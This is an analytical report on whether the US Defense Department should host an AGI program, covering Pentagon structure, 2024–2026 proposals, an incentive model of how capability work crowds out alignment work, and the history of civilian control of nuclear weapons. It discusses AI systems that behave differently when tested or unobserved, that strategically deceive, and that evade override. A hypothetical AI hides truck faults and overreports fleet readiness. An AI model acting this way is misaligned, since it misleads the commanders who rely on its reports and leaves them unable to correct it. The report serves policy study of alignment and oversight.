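# The Defense Department as the institutional home for a US AGI program

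## How the Defense Department works and why its ownership of AGI would matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of tasks. Private companies build the most capable AI systems in the United States, and no public record shows a government program to build AGI. Since 2024, however, some proposals have called for placing one in the Defense Department, which runs the American armed forces. The department is also called the Pentagon, after its headquarters, and since September 2025 it has used the additional name Department of War. It could house an AGI program in its main research agency, its central AI office or a new organization.

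For now, we can judge how an AGI program would fare in the Defense Department only by analogy. The department has funded ambitious AI research, built missile defenses under special rules, bought computing power on a huge scale and shared control of nuclear weapons with civilians. None of these efforts was an AGI program, but each combined slow, cautious work with urgent demand.

Lawmakers have defined AGI somewhat differently. In the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), Senator Mike Rounds used the term for systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Under that wording, a system could qualify before anyone had shown it doing the tasks, and it would be compared with human intelligence in general, which is a lower standard than expert skill. Congress later set up a Pentagon committee on advanced AI through the yearly defense policy law, the National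 Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" several times but does not define it.

A newer official term adds to the confusion. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change does not mark a technical milestone. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems beyond human-level general intelligence.

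Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend, including when nobody is checking. It is the work most at stake in choosing which institution runs an AGI program, because a program can appear to succeed for years without it.

### Who does what in the Pentagon

The Defense Department has more than 2.8 million service members and civilians at over 4,800 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The secretary of defense has legal authority over all of them, and a largely civilian staff handles policy, planning and money for the secretary. The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces, while eleven combatant commands direct those forces in war. Seven of the commands cover regions such as the Middle East or the Indo-Pacific, and four cover functions such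 as cyber operations. Orders run from the president to the secretary to the head of a combatant command.

So the department's buyers, in effect, serve the commands that do the fighting. The Congressional Research Service describes the commands' operational needs as the primary driver of military requirements across the department.

Research has its own chief. The under secretary for research and engineering, the research under secretary for short, is the department's chief technology officer and outranks everyone but the secretary and the deputy secretary on matters within the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on that post, updated in February 2026, describes a reorganization that Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026. Two of the candidate homes for an AGI program now report directly to the research under secretary:

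- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays outside teams to attempt high-risk research.
- The CDAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, spreads AI through the department. It is the office that now carries the Super Intelligence name.

The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary but has since been moved down a level. Some analysts warned that the change could bury its work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), while Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, argued that it could now move faster. The choice between DARPA and the CDAO now matters less, because either would put the program under the same official. A new entity, such as a defense agency, might avoid reporting to that official. The secretary can create a defense agency by order for work that several services need, and 20 already exist.

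The independent test office, formally the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is outside the research chain. It reports on whether weapons work when typical users operate them in realistic conditions, which is a harder test than a developer's own.

Several officials and bodies share power over a program. Each service sets the requirements for its own programs under *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Department of War memo that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed in November. A council of senior officers ranks the operational problems that the services share. The deputy secretary decides how to divide the department's yearly budget request, and Congress authorizes and appropriates the money. The secretary or the deputy can stop a program, and Congress can stop one by refusing to fund it. A board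 led by the deputy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can also single out one service's requirement or activity for change or termination, though Feinberg's memo allows this only as an exception. The test office can report unfavorable findings about a program but cannot cancel it.

Under Feinberg's memo, the research under secretary, who would probably own an AGI program, already has a standing duty to run experiments on the top-ranked operational problems and recommend solutions for funding from a special reserve. The list of problems starts with the needs of current and planned operations. A question about how an AI system behaves when unobserved could get onto that list, but somebody would first have to present it as an operational problem.

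### Two predictions about alignment under military ownership

One prediction is that operational work would take time, money and attention away from alignment work because it is better rewarded or easier to measure. For example, a commander who is short of intelligence analysts wants a system that can read satellite images this year, and a researcher who suspects that the system behaves differently when tested can only offer a delay.

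The department's recent orders favor the commander. Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for its leading projects and told it to report on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Feinberg ended the requirements memo by saying that any organization in the department that isn't speeding up the delivery of capabilities for pressing operational problems must "adapt or be realigned". In a speech on acquisition (the process by which the department sets requirements, finds money, awards contracts, and tests and fields what it buys), Hegseth called for officials to "increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk". The law firm Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process* also quotes him as willing to buy an "85% solution" and improve it later.

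The argument for buying an incomplete system now and fixing it later is serious and seems about right for radios and trucks, but it transfers badly to AGI. Troops who wait ten years for a perfect radio have to use a bad one in the meantime. In a memo that DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, quoted at length, Hegseth blamed "broken incentives" that reward meeting every specification at the expense of delivering on time. When a radio or truck arrives incomplete, users find the missing 15 percent and complain, and the maker fixes it. This approach assumes that failures are visible and that the buyer survives them, but the hardest alignment failures to catch are the ones a system does not show while people are watching.

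Staffing numbers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Crowding out could explain the vacancies, but so could hiring rules or better pay elsewhere.

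The argument for the opposite prediction is that a military has a reason to care about control that a chatbot maker lacks, because a weapon that does not do as its operators direct is useless to them and may kill them. The department also has the means to pursue control, as the largest funder of federal research, with resources heading toward $1.4 trillion a year. It has long experience of keeping secrets, which matters if the danger is that a rival steals a trained system, and it can make people follow tedious procedures for decades.

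According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. It also ordered "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments. It told the new committee, in Section 1535, to consider how humans could override advanced AI through technical or other controls. These instructions to write rules and set up facilities show what Congress wants, but they are little evidence of what a program under deadline would do.

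Even the department's appetite for risk could help alignment research. When the Senate Armed Services Committee backed reviving the research under secretary's post in 2016, it argued that "occasional failure cannot be stigmatized". Alignment research fails often, and an institution that tolerates failed experiments might be a better place for it than one that must ship a product. But the committee wanted failures that are quick, cheap and lead toward a success, and an alignment project may take years to establish that a promising method does not work.

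### A system that obeys and a system that is aligned

Most of the case for military ownership concerns control, which is only part of alignment. Suppose a commander tells an AI system to keep 90 percent of a truck fleet ready for use. The system postpones inspections, so that faults go unrecorded, and reports that 92 percent of the trucks are ready. It has followed its instruction, and it would stop at once if the commander told it to. But the commander has a fleet of broken trucks and, not knowing this, has no reason to override the system.

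Obedience can also be misleading as evidence. A system may have learned to follow orders only during tests, and even a thousand successful tests would not reveal this. A perfectly obedient system would also carry out an unlawful order from its commander, which the department does not want from its people. They have a duty to refuse such orders, and a system with the same disposition would sometimes disobey its commander.

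A commander can closely watch one AI system, but not ten thousand of them working faster than any staff can read. At that scale, following orders has to include following their purpose when nobody is looking, which is a good part of alignment. The military's need for control would therefore probably create demand for alignment research, at least once leaders saw the gap between control and alignment. Whether they would see it depends on what the program measures and rewards.

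### Crowding out as a problem of incentives

Economists have a standard model for this. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to bonuses, because most jobs contain several tasks. A bonus for the task the employer can measure increases effort on that task, but some of that effort comes from the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, will drill for the test and neglect things like curiosity that it does not measure.

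In the simplest version a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the sponsor can measure only the first. The sponsor pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α on measured output. The best rate for the sponsor is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the sponsor of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much effort the second task loses for each unit the first gains. In the denominator, σ² is the noise in the measurement, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome to the worker. Noisier measurement and greater risk aversion both make the best bonus smaller. If the sponsor values both tasks equally and effort moves between them one for one, the numerator is zero, so the best bonus is zero.

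Suppose a program head has 100 researcher-weeks to allocate. A capability milestone and an alignment finding each take 10 weeks, and the sponsor values them equally. A milestone always earns the program head 10 points. A finding earns 10 points only if reviewers notice it, which happens with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The program head therefore puts all 100 weeks into capability, completing ten milestones and earning 100 points.

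Nobody in this story is hostile to alignment, and the sponsor's own preferences never enter the calculation. The sponsor could come to value a finding at five times a milestone and the split would stay at 100 to nothing, because the points have not moved. (If the value of the two outputs simply added up in equal amounts, the sponsor would not mind the result. The harm comes when a tenth milestone is worth less than a first finding, which is surely the normal case for a system that people intend to use.)

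The sponsor could award more points for findings. Their expected reward exceeds the milestone's once a noticed finding earns more than 50 points, because 0.2 times the award is then more than 10. At 51 points, ten findings are worth 102 points in expectation, and a program head who cares only about the average would move all 100 weeks to alignment rather than split them between alignment and the milestone. A cautious program head might not move any, since there is about an 11 percent chance that reviewers notice none of the ten findings and the year's work earns nothing.

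Large rewards on a noisy measure also encourage gaming. A team earns points when reviewers notice its work, and there are easier ways to get noticed than to discover something. Suppose a team can make a trivial flaw look important in 2 weeks, and reviewers notice it as often as a real finding. At 51 points each time reviewers notice, 100 weeks of trivial flaws would earn an expected 510 points, compared with 102 for honest work. Larger rewards give teams more reason to learn what reviewers like.

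The sponsor could instead reserve 30 weeks for alignment regardless of the points. The program then produces seven milestones and three findings, and the program head expects 70 + 6 = 76 points. No payment in the example could produce this mix. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered their model to explain bureaucratic constraints in general and how organizations allocate tasks to different jobs. The second use suggests another remedy, a separate alignment team. Reserving weeks leaves the program head 24 points worse off than before, with a strong incentive to relabel capability work as alignment. In about half of all years reviewers will notice none of the three findings, and the reserved weeks will look like waste to anyone seeking savings. A separate team would still have to compete for its budget, though not for weeks.

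Compared with this model, the Pentagon's current reforms mostly strengthen rewards for what is easy to count. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for scorecards that track the delivery of capability and the growth of production, cash awards for program managers whose risks succeed, and fewer people overseeing tests. It also calls for more testers and better test ranges. A scorecard could in principle include alignment, but reviewers would need a measure they could trust, and such a measure is hard to build for behavior that appears only when nobody is checking.

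The same arithmetic applies to a private laboratory, though the numbers differ. A researcher with an awkward finding there is in the same position, with a product release in place of the milestone and revenue or a lead over a rival in place of the points. Secrecy in a military program would leave fewer outsiders who might notice a finding, while a company's customers and critics can at least test what it sells. But Congress can reserve money for alignment by law and audit how the department uses it, whereas a company's managers can usually drop such a promise when a competitor pulls ahead. A Pentagon program should be compared with private laboratories as they are, including the commercial pressure they face.

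## Proposals to give the Pentagon an AGI program, 2024 to 2026

Since November 2024, a federal commission, a think tank, two members of Congress and President Trump have proposed new duties or organizations for advanced AI. The Pentagon's role in these proposals ranges from deciding whose chip orders come first to running an AI laboratory. None of the proposals that have taken effect gives the department a laboratory. A House amendment of June 2026 comes close, but it would only have the department study the idea.

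### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission's detailed requests left the work with companies, even though the comparison to the Army's wartime atomic bomb project suggests military ownership. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the project's supplies the government's highest priority rating, DX.

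A supplier must fill DX-rated orders before any others. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 AI chips a month and has promised them all to a social media company. If the AGI project places a DX-rated order for 4,000, the social media company gets only 6,000 that month. The secretary of defense would have had real power over how fast the program grew but little over what it built. Neither request addressed whether the resulting systems would do what people intended.

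In early 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, addressed a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, that came closer to proposing military ownership. It recommended pursuing several AGI "moonshots" at once, including a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. Military engineers and quick permits would speed up construction, and the government would have AGI applications close at hand. A general would lead the project and report to the president's AI czar, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to get Covid-19 vaccines into use quickly.

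Under this plan the Pentagon would supply the land and the person in charge, but the White House would give the orders. The model was Warp Speed, in which military staff handled logistics, companies developed the vaccines, and the Food and Drug Administration judged their safety. But the think tank proposed no counterpart to the FDA for AGI. Its long list of defensive measures covers theft, export controls, cybersecurity and openly released models, and it mentions "safe and controllable" AGI only once, as the goal of an institute in Beijing.

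### Arguments over military leadership

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the Apollo Moon program is a better model for an AGI program than the Manhattan Project. Craig Martell was the first person to run the CDAO, one of the candidate homes for such a program, and Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation. They point out that the Manhattan Project was meant to produce only a bomb, while AGI would be useful almost everywhere. In their view, the country that gains most will be the one that spreads AI through its economy, and a secret military program is badly placed to do that.

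They also expected secrecy to reduce public trust in the program. They cited nuclear power, which people still associate with the bomb even though, by their count, it has caused 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years. They feared that a militarized race would favor China if AGI depends on building power stations and data centers quickly, because they say China adds generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

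Chessen and Martell estimate that the programs behind the two models each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, equivalent to around $100 billion today. Chessen and Martell would spend part of an Apollo-style budget on safety and security research and part on technical approaches that companies neglect.

Most of this bears on whether people would accept AGI, which is a separate question from whether it would be aligned. Openness is more relevant to alignment, because it lets outsiders check a program's work. But civilian programs can also face deadlines. NASA had to reach the Moon before 1970, and three Apollo astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA could see that something had gone wrong, but an AGI program under a similar deadline might not.

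Jake Kwon, an Army general, and Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), propose a different division of labor in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. They argue that AI now advances mainly through better data, more chips and greater scale, using mathematics that everyone in the field knows, so the country needs a large network of firms more than it needs scientists in a secret town. The Army would help build data centers and power plants, calling up reservists for short periods if necessary. It would protect the sites with teams of counterintelligence agents, data scientists and cyber specialists, and would be the first part of the military to use AI widely.

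If Kwon and Jensen are right about how AI advances, the Pentagon does not need its own laboratory to get capable systems. Their argument does not extend to alignment, because there is no known method that engineers could simply scale up. The Army would host, guard and eagerly buy systems that others were responsible for making reliable. Kwon and Jensen do want the Army to invest in benchmarking and in "uplift modeling", which studies how people do a task with AI. Such tests could show an officer whether a planning tool saves time, but not whether it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

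Mark Beall, who worked in the Pentagon's leadership in 2018, gives alignment far more attention. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on how the country should prepare for AGI, he called for funding alignment research "at levels matching the Manhattan Project", which would be about $100 billion a year by Chessen and Martell's conversion. He also wanted classified tests for loss of control and shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system could not override. He did not say which agency should do the work.

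Beall treats government ownership as a last resort. He says that if AGI threatened the constitutional order, a "Manhattan-scale project" built on government partnerships might become necessary, and allies could buy in. He distinguishes a race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race to keep superintelligence under human control, and warns that treating them as one would be catastrophic.

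A Pentagon AGI program would make the two races easy to confuse, because the department exists to prevail over rivals. Beall's own talk shows how close the two aims can be, since he also wanted the department to remove the barriers that keep AI from troops, so that months of work would take days. If one office had both jobs, commanders would ask every week for faster delivery, and hardly anyone would ask for alignment results.

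### The steering committee that Congress ordered

The first proposal in Congress came in July 2025, when Senator Rounds introduced S. 2604, a bill that would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. The committee would have planned how the department could adopt AGI and pay for it, including through purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. These are ways to buy from or lend to companies, which suggests the bill favored backing private developers.

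The version Congress enacted that December, as Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, dropped the list of financing methods, and put more weight on risk. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what adversaries are doing, assess how advanced AI would affect commanders, and set measurable goals for the department. Because the law does not define AGI, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition to explain the provision.

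The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of the CDAO. Unlike most advisory panels, these officials could act on what they learned. The secretary may add members, but the law does not guarantee a seat to DARPA or the independent test office, so the committee could lack the officials with the most experience of finding out that a system does not work.

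Congress required the department to create the committee by April 1, 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans. As of June 30, no public material showed that the department had created the committee or that it had met, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. They note that the law does not require the department to announce either event, so the lack of public material is weak evidence of neglect. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part of the report.

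Even if the committee had started on time, the required schedule of one meeting every three months would have allowed only three or four before the report is due. The law also provides no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy members will send subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. After the report is due, the committee has 11 months before it ends on December 31, 2027, but the law doesn't require it to produce anything else.

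They also found a gap in a neighboring provision, in which Congress told the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The definition of a major system excludes any system that has fewer than 500 users a year, or that the department uses only for research or testing and has not deployed. An AGI in a Pentagon laboratory with 200 researchers working on it would be exempt from the required assessment on both grounds, though the department could still choose to assess it.

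Hegseth's own guidance gives little reason to expect that it would. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may not have meant alignment in the sense researchers use, but an official deciding whether to delay a system would probably still treat the memo as a reason not to.

### Harrigan's amendment and the "Department-led project"

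The idea of a Pentagon laboratory reached a legislative text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered in June to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. The CDAO would run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and take on eight new duties:

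- review industry, scientific and classified documents on AGI, including AI companies' own risk frameworks;
- define tiers of AGI for use in intelligence gathering, procurement and strategy;
- run wargames and other exercises on crises and opportunities that AGI could bring;
- write plans for responding to them alongside AI developers and the owners of computing clusters;
- look for gaps in the department's powers, staff and relationships;
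- work out how to limit the spread of dangerous systems, possibly borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets;
- assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI;
- prepare strategies to protect research insights and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from foreign governments.

The assessment of a Department-led project would cover its chain of command, size, location, staff and resources. It would also cover physical and computer security, measures against Chinese spies, emergency response plans and geopolitics. Harrigan's list does not include how the project would align its system or who would test it. A conscientious official could address loss of control under "emergency response plans", but would then be planning for the failure without first asking how to prevent it.

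The amendment mentions alignment in two places. The CDAO would have to write minimum qualifications for its AGI staff, including expertise in safety and alignment research. It would also have to teach every general, admiral and senior civilian executive about "safety, alignment, and control challenges relevant to military applications". The amendment does not assign the office any alignment research. The only research program it orders is a classified effort to counter adversaries' military AI.

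The requirement to define tiers of AGI is the best opportunity for alignment researchers. Harrigan wants the definitions to cover "strategic deception" and "model autonomy". An office that must describe a deceptive system has some reason to learn how to detect one, though it could meet the requirement with a written definition alone.

Another clause would make the omission of alignment research worse by requiring the CDAO to give Congress measurable benchmarks for every duty within 180 days and to explain in later reports each one it missed. Wargames, plans and briefings are easy to count, but no benchmark would cover an analyst's year of studying whether a model hides its abilities from testers. A ninth duty to fund alignment research would at least have given such work a benchmark, even if a poor one.

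The CDAO would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging the value of a large new project that it might itself lead, and offices rarely recommend against their own growth. Harrigan plainly had doubts about the office, because the amendment also orders the secretary to report on its "specific deficiencies" in structure, staff and results. An outside body such as the GAO would be a better judge of the project's value.

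An amendment of this kind takes effect only if the House adopts it and the final law keeps it. In July 2026 Basumallik and colleagues described the House and Senate committee versions of the bill, which covered autonomous weapons, AI agents, procurement and the reporting of AI incidents. They did not mention a Department-led AGI project. This omission is weak evidence about the amendment's fate, since members offer floor amendments after the committees have finished.

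### From the AI Force to the Super Intelligence Force

On September 19, 2026, Trump wrote in a post, "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did [the] Space Force" (Klippenstein 2026, *Trump Announces New "AI Force"*). In the same announcement, he rejected tech leaders' warnings about the speed of AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. He gave few details about the force's mission, authority or place in government (Graham 2026, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*).

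People filled in the details according to their own preferences. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, saw a way to build AI expertise in the Pentagon and across the government. Representative Rich McCormick, a former Navy commander, welcomed a push to move faster than China. Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI hardware company, wanted the force to commission AI work on cyber and biological defense under strict security clearance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, preferred a White House coordinator because AI affects so many agencies. An unnamed industry representative feared that the government would use the Pentagon to dominate the technology rather than have civilian agencies regulate it.

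Klippenstein thought the argument over who would control AI had pushed aside concern about AI itself. The reactions he collected support his view, since none of the supporters mentioned making the systems reliable. But these were quick comments on a vague announcement, and it would be unfair to treat them as considered plans.

The Super Intelligence Force, which emerged on October 4, was much closer to what Kratsios wanted. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, public interest groups and others. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research under secretary, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. They report to Trump and the White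 House chief of staff. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent also take part.

The Pentagon therefore got one of the task force's four leadership seats, held by Michael, and no laboratory. The seat may matter more than that suggests, because DARPA and the CDAO both report to him. If the task force ever decided that the government should build AGI, he would already oversee two organizations that might build it, while the other three leaders run organizations that do other work.

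### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the AI Force was being reduced to a task force, Hegseth announced on September 30 that the department was creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the forces. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the twelfth combatant command. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up a component for it.

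The command is meant to fix an acquisition system that lags behind technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Observers expect it to change how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones, and it will have what Hegseth called "service-like authorities". The department had asked for $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, about triple its earlier spending, according to *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026).

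None of this amounts to an AGI program, since a drone that finds its own way to a target can be a narrow system. But the command would probably become one of the most eager users of any AGI the Pentagon built, and it would have a four-star officer to press its requests. Comparing the $74 billion with the steering committee's lack of a budget is a little unfair, because drones are expensive and a committee mostly needs its members' time, but the committee's lack of staff is harder to excuse.

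### A service, a command or an agency

An AGI program could in principle be a military service (as the name "AI Force" suggested), a combatant command (the form Hegseth chose for autonomous weapons) or a defense agency (like DARPA). These forms differ in who can create them, how they get money and how well they could run a laboratory.

| Form | Who creates it | Where its money comes from | Fitness to run a laboratory |
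|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | Congress, by law | Its own accounts in the defense budget | Fair: services have laboratories, but their main job is to recruit, train and equip forces |
| Combatant command | The president, through the secretary of defense | Mostly the services, though Congress gives some commands their own funds | Poor: the commander's first concern is current operations |
| Defense agency | The secretary, by order, or Congress, by law | Its own lines in the defense-wide budget | Good: it can do research full time under a civilian director |

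A new military service takes the longest to set up. Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin work on a Space Force in June 2018, and Congress created it in December 2019. Klippenstein quoted Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, as crediting the Space Force's success to the doctrine, money and staffing rules that Congress can provide, and as seeing nothing comparable for AI. Military staffing rules would suit AGI research poorly anyway, because officers usually change posts every two or three years. A five-year alignment project could have three different heads, each needing results to show before moving on.

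A combatant command is quicker to create, and "service-like authorities" could ease its shortage of money. The precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress gave its own budget and the power to buy equipment in the 1980s. Its success supports letting people who fight choose their equipment, but the same arrangement would suit AGI research poorly because it would put the program under the users most impatient for results. A researcher who wanted another six months to investigate a strange result would have to ask the officer who was waiting to use the system.

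A defense agency is the best form for a Pentagon AGI program. It commands no troops, it can hire civilian scientists for long periods, and the secretary can create one without a new law, although Congress still has to fund it. DARPA and the Missile Defense Agency are both defense agencies but work very differently, so the program's charter would matter more than its status as a defense agency. An agency created only by the secretary's order is also easy to reorganize. Hegseth has already moved the CDAO down a level, and a later secretary could do the same to an AGI agency whose findings were inconvenient.

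Congress could make that harder by establishing the agency in law and giving alignment research its own budget line, so that managers would need to go back to Congress before moving large sums out of it. The charter would also have to specify who can stop a deployment when researchers find a problem. If only the agency's director can, the director will weigh each finding against the schedule and the commanders waiting for the system. An official outside the agency would find it easier to refuse, if they could see the evidence and had staff who understood it.

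## Nuclear weapons and reactors: how the military came to share control of safety

The Army built the atomic bomb, but a civilian agency took over the program less than eighteen months after Hiroshima, a fact that people who call for a second Manhattan Project tend to leave out. The armed forces have shared responsibility for nuclear weapons with civilians ever since, and they also share responsibility for the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers. This arrangement is a better guide to a Pentagon AGI program than the wartime project, because it has lasted long enough for safety engineers and commanders to disagree many times about real equipment.

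### What Army ownership made possible

Vannevar Bush, the civilian in charge of wartime research, recommended to President Roosevelt that Army engineers take full responsibility for developing the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan District Formed*. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942. General Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took command in September. A pamphlet by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes Groves as directing all aspects of the project, with many staff from the Corps' existing districts. They had experience in contracting and construction, which made up most of the work.

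Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* likens the District to a large construction company. By the end of the war it had spent about $2.2 billion on factories and towns in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, and on research in university laboratories. At its peak in 1944 it employed roughly 125,000 people. Groves obtained the highest priority rating for materials soon after taking command, and the District could afford to try several ways of making bomb fuel at once, knowing that some might fail. An Army-run AGI program could probably do the same for chips and power stations. But the physics stayed mostly with civilian scientists, who designed the bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory, for which the University of California held the contract.

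Groves' secrecy created at least one serious hazard, which the physicist Richard Feynman described in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). Workers at the Tennessee plant were storing uranium in solution without knowing what it was for. Their officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and kept less than that in one place, but they did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes a much smaller quantity dangerous. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the tanks, and Feynman went to explain the danger. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Feynman that if the Army refused to let the plant's staff hear the physics, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The Army gave way because it needed Los Alamos. A safety researcher with less leverage might have failed.

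### Why Congress moved the program to civilians

The War Department wanted military control of atomic energy to continue in peacetime. General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a private attorney, began drafting a law to do this before the war ended, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman urged Congress to support the resulting May-Johnson bill in October 1945. The bill would have created a part-time commission that could include serving military officers.

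Royall and Marbury wanted experts to run atomic energy with little political interference. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commissioners would have served indefinite terms, and the president would have had only limited power to remove them. Protecting experts from politics is a respectable aim, and the Navy's reactor program later achieved much of it, but these terms would also have protected the military officers among the commissioners.

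Many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected to the bill. Atomic Archive reports that they had put up with military control of research during the war but thought it unacceptable in peacetime, when they expected to exchange findings freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules. Some talked of breaking the Army's rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. But scientists were divided, and Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the project's most eminent physicists, found the bill acceptable.

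Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December. Groves opposed it because he thought it had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. He also objected to requiring full-time commissioners, since he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people (Atomic Archive records all three objections).

Congress passed a revised version of McMahon's bill in the summer of 1946. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) states that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society, and that "unknown factors are involved". The same could be said of AGI. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time members, which took over the laboratories and factories on January 1, 1947.

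The military kept a good deal of control. A Military Liaison Committee could object to the commission's decisions on weapons, and the service secretaries could take its objections to the president. A serving officer ran the commission's division of military application, and the president could order the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces. The final act also kept strict secrecy rules. Scientists had complained about ten-year sentences, but it allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on atomic secrets intending to harm the United States. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, told The Harvard Crimson, in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, that the legislation was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

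Congress could move the bomb program because the government owned nearly all of it. Private companies own the leading AI laboratories, so a transfer on that scale would require the government to buy or seize them. If the Pentagon built its own AGI laboratory, Congress could move that one, but probably only before the armed forces came to depend on it. Congress moved the bomb program at a similarly early stage, in 1946, when the country had only a handful of bombs.

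### Always and never

The commission controlled early bombs by keeping their nuclear material, which sat in capsules apart from the rest of the weapon. The history of what followed comes largely from *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). William Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, and "S2C" stands for safety, security and use control. He recalls that the civilian custodian of the capsules at a storage site was a junior official living as a guest on a military base. Even so, a bomb without its capsule could not produce a nuclear explosion, however badly it was handled.

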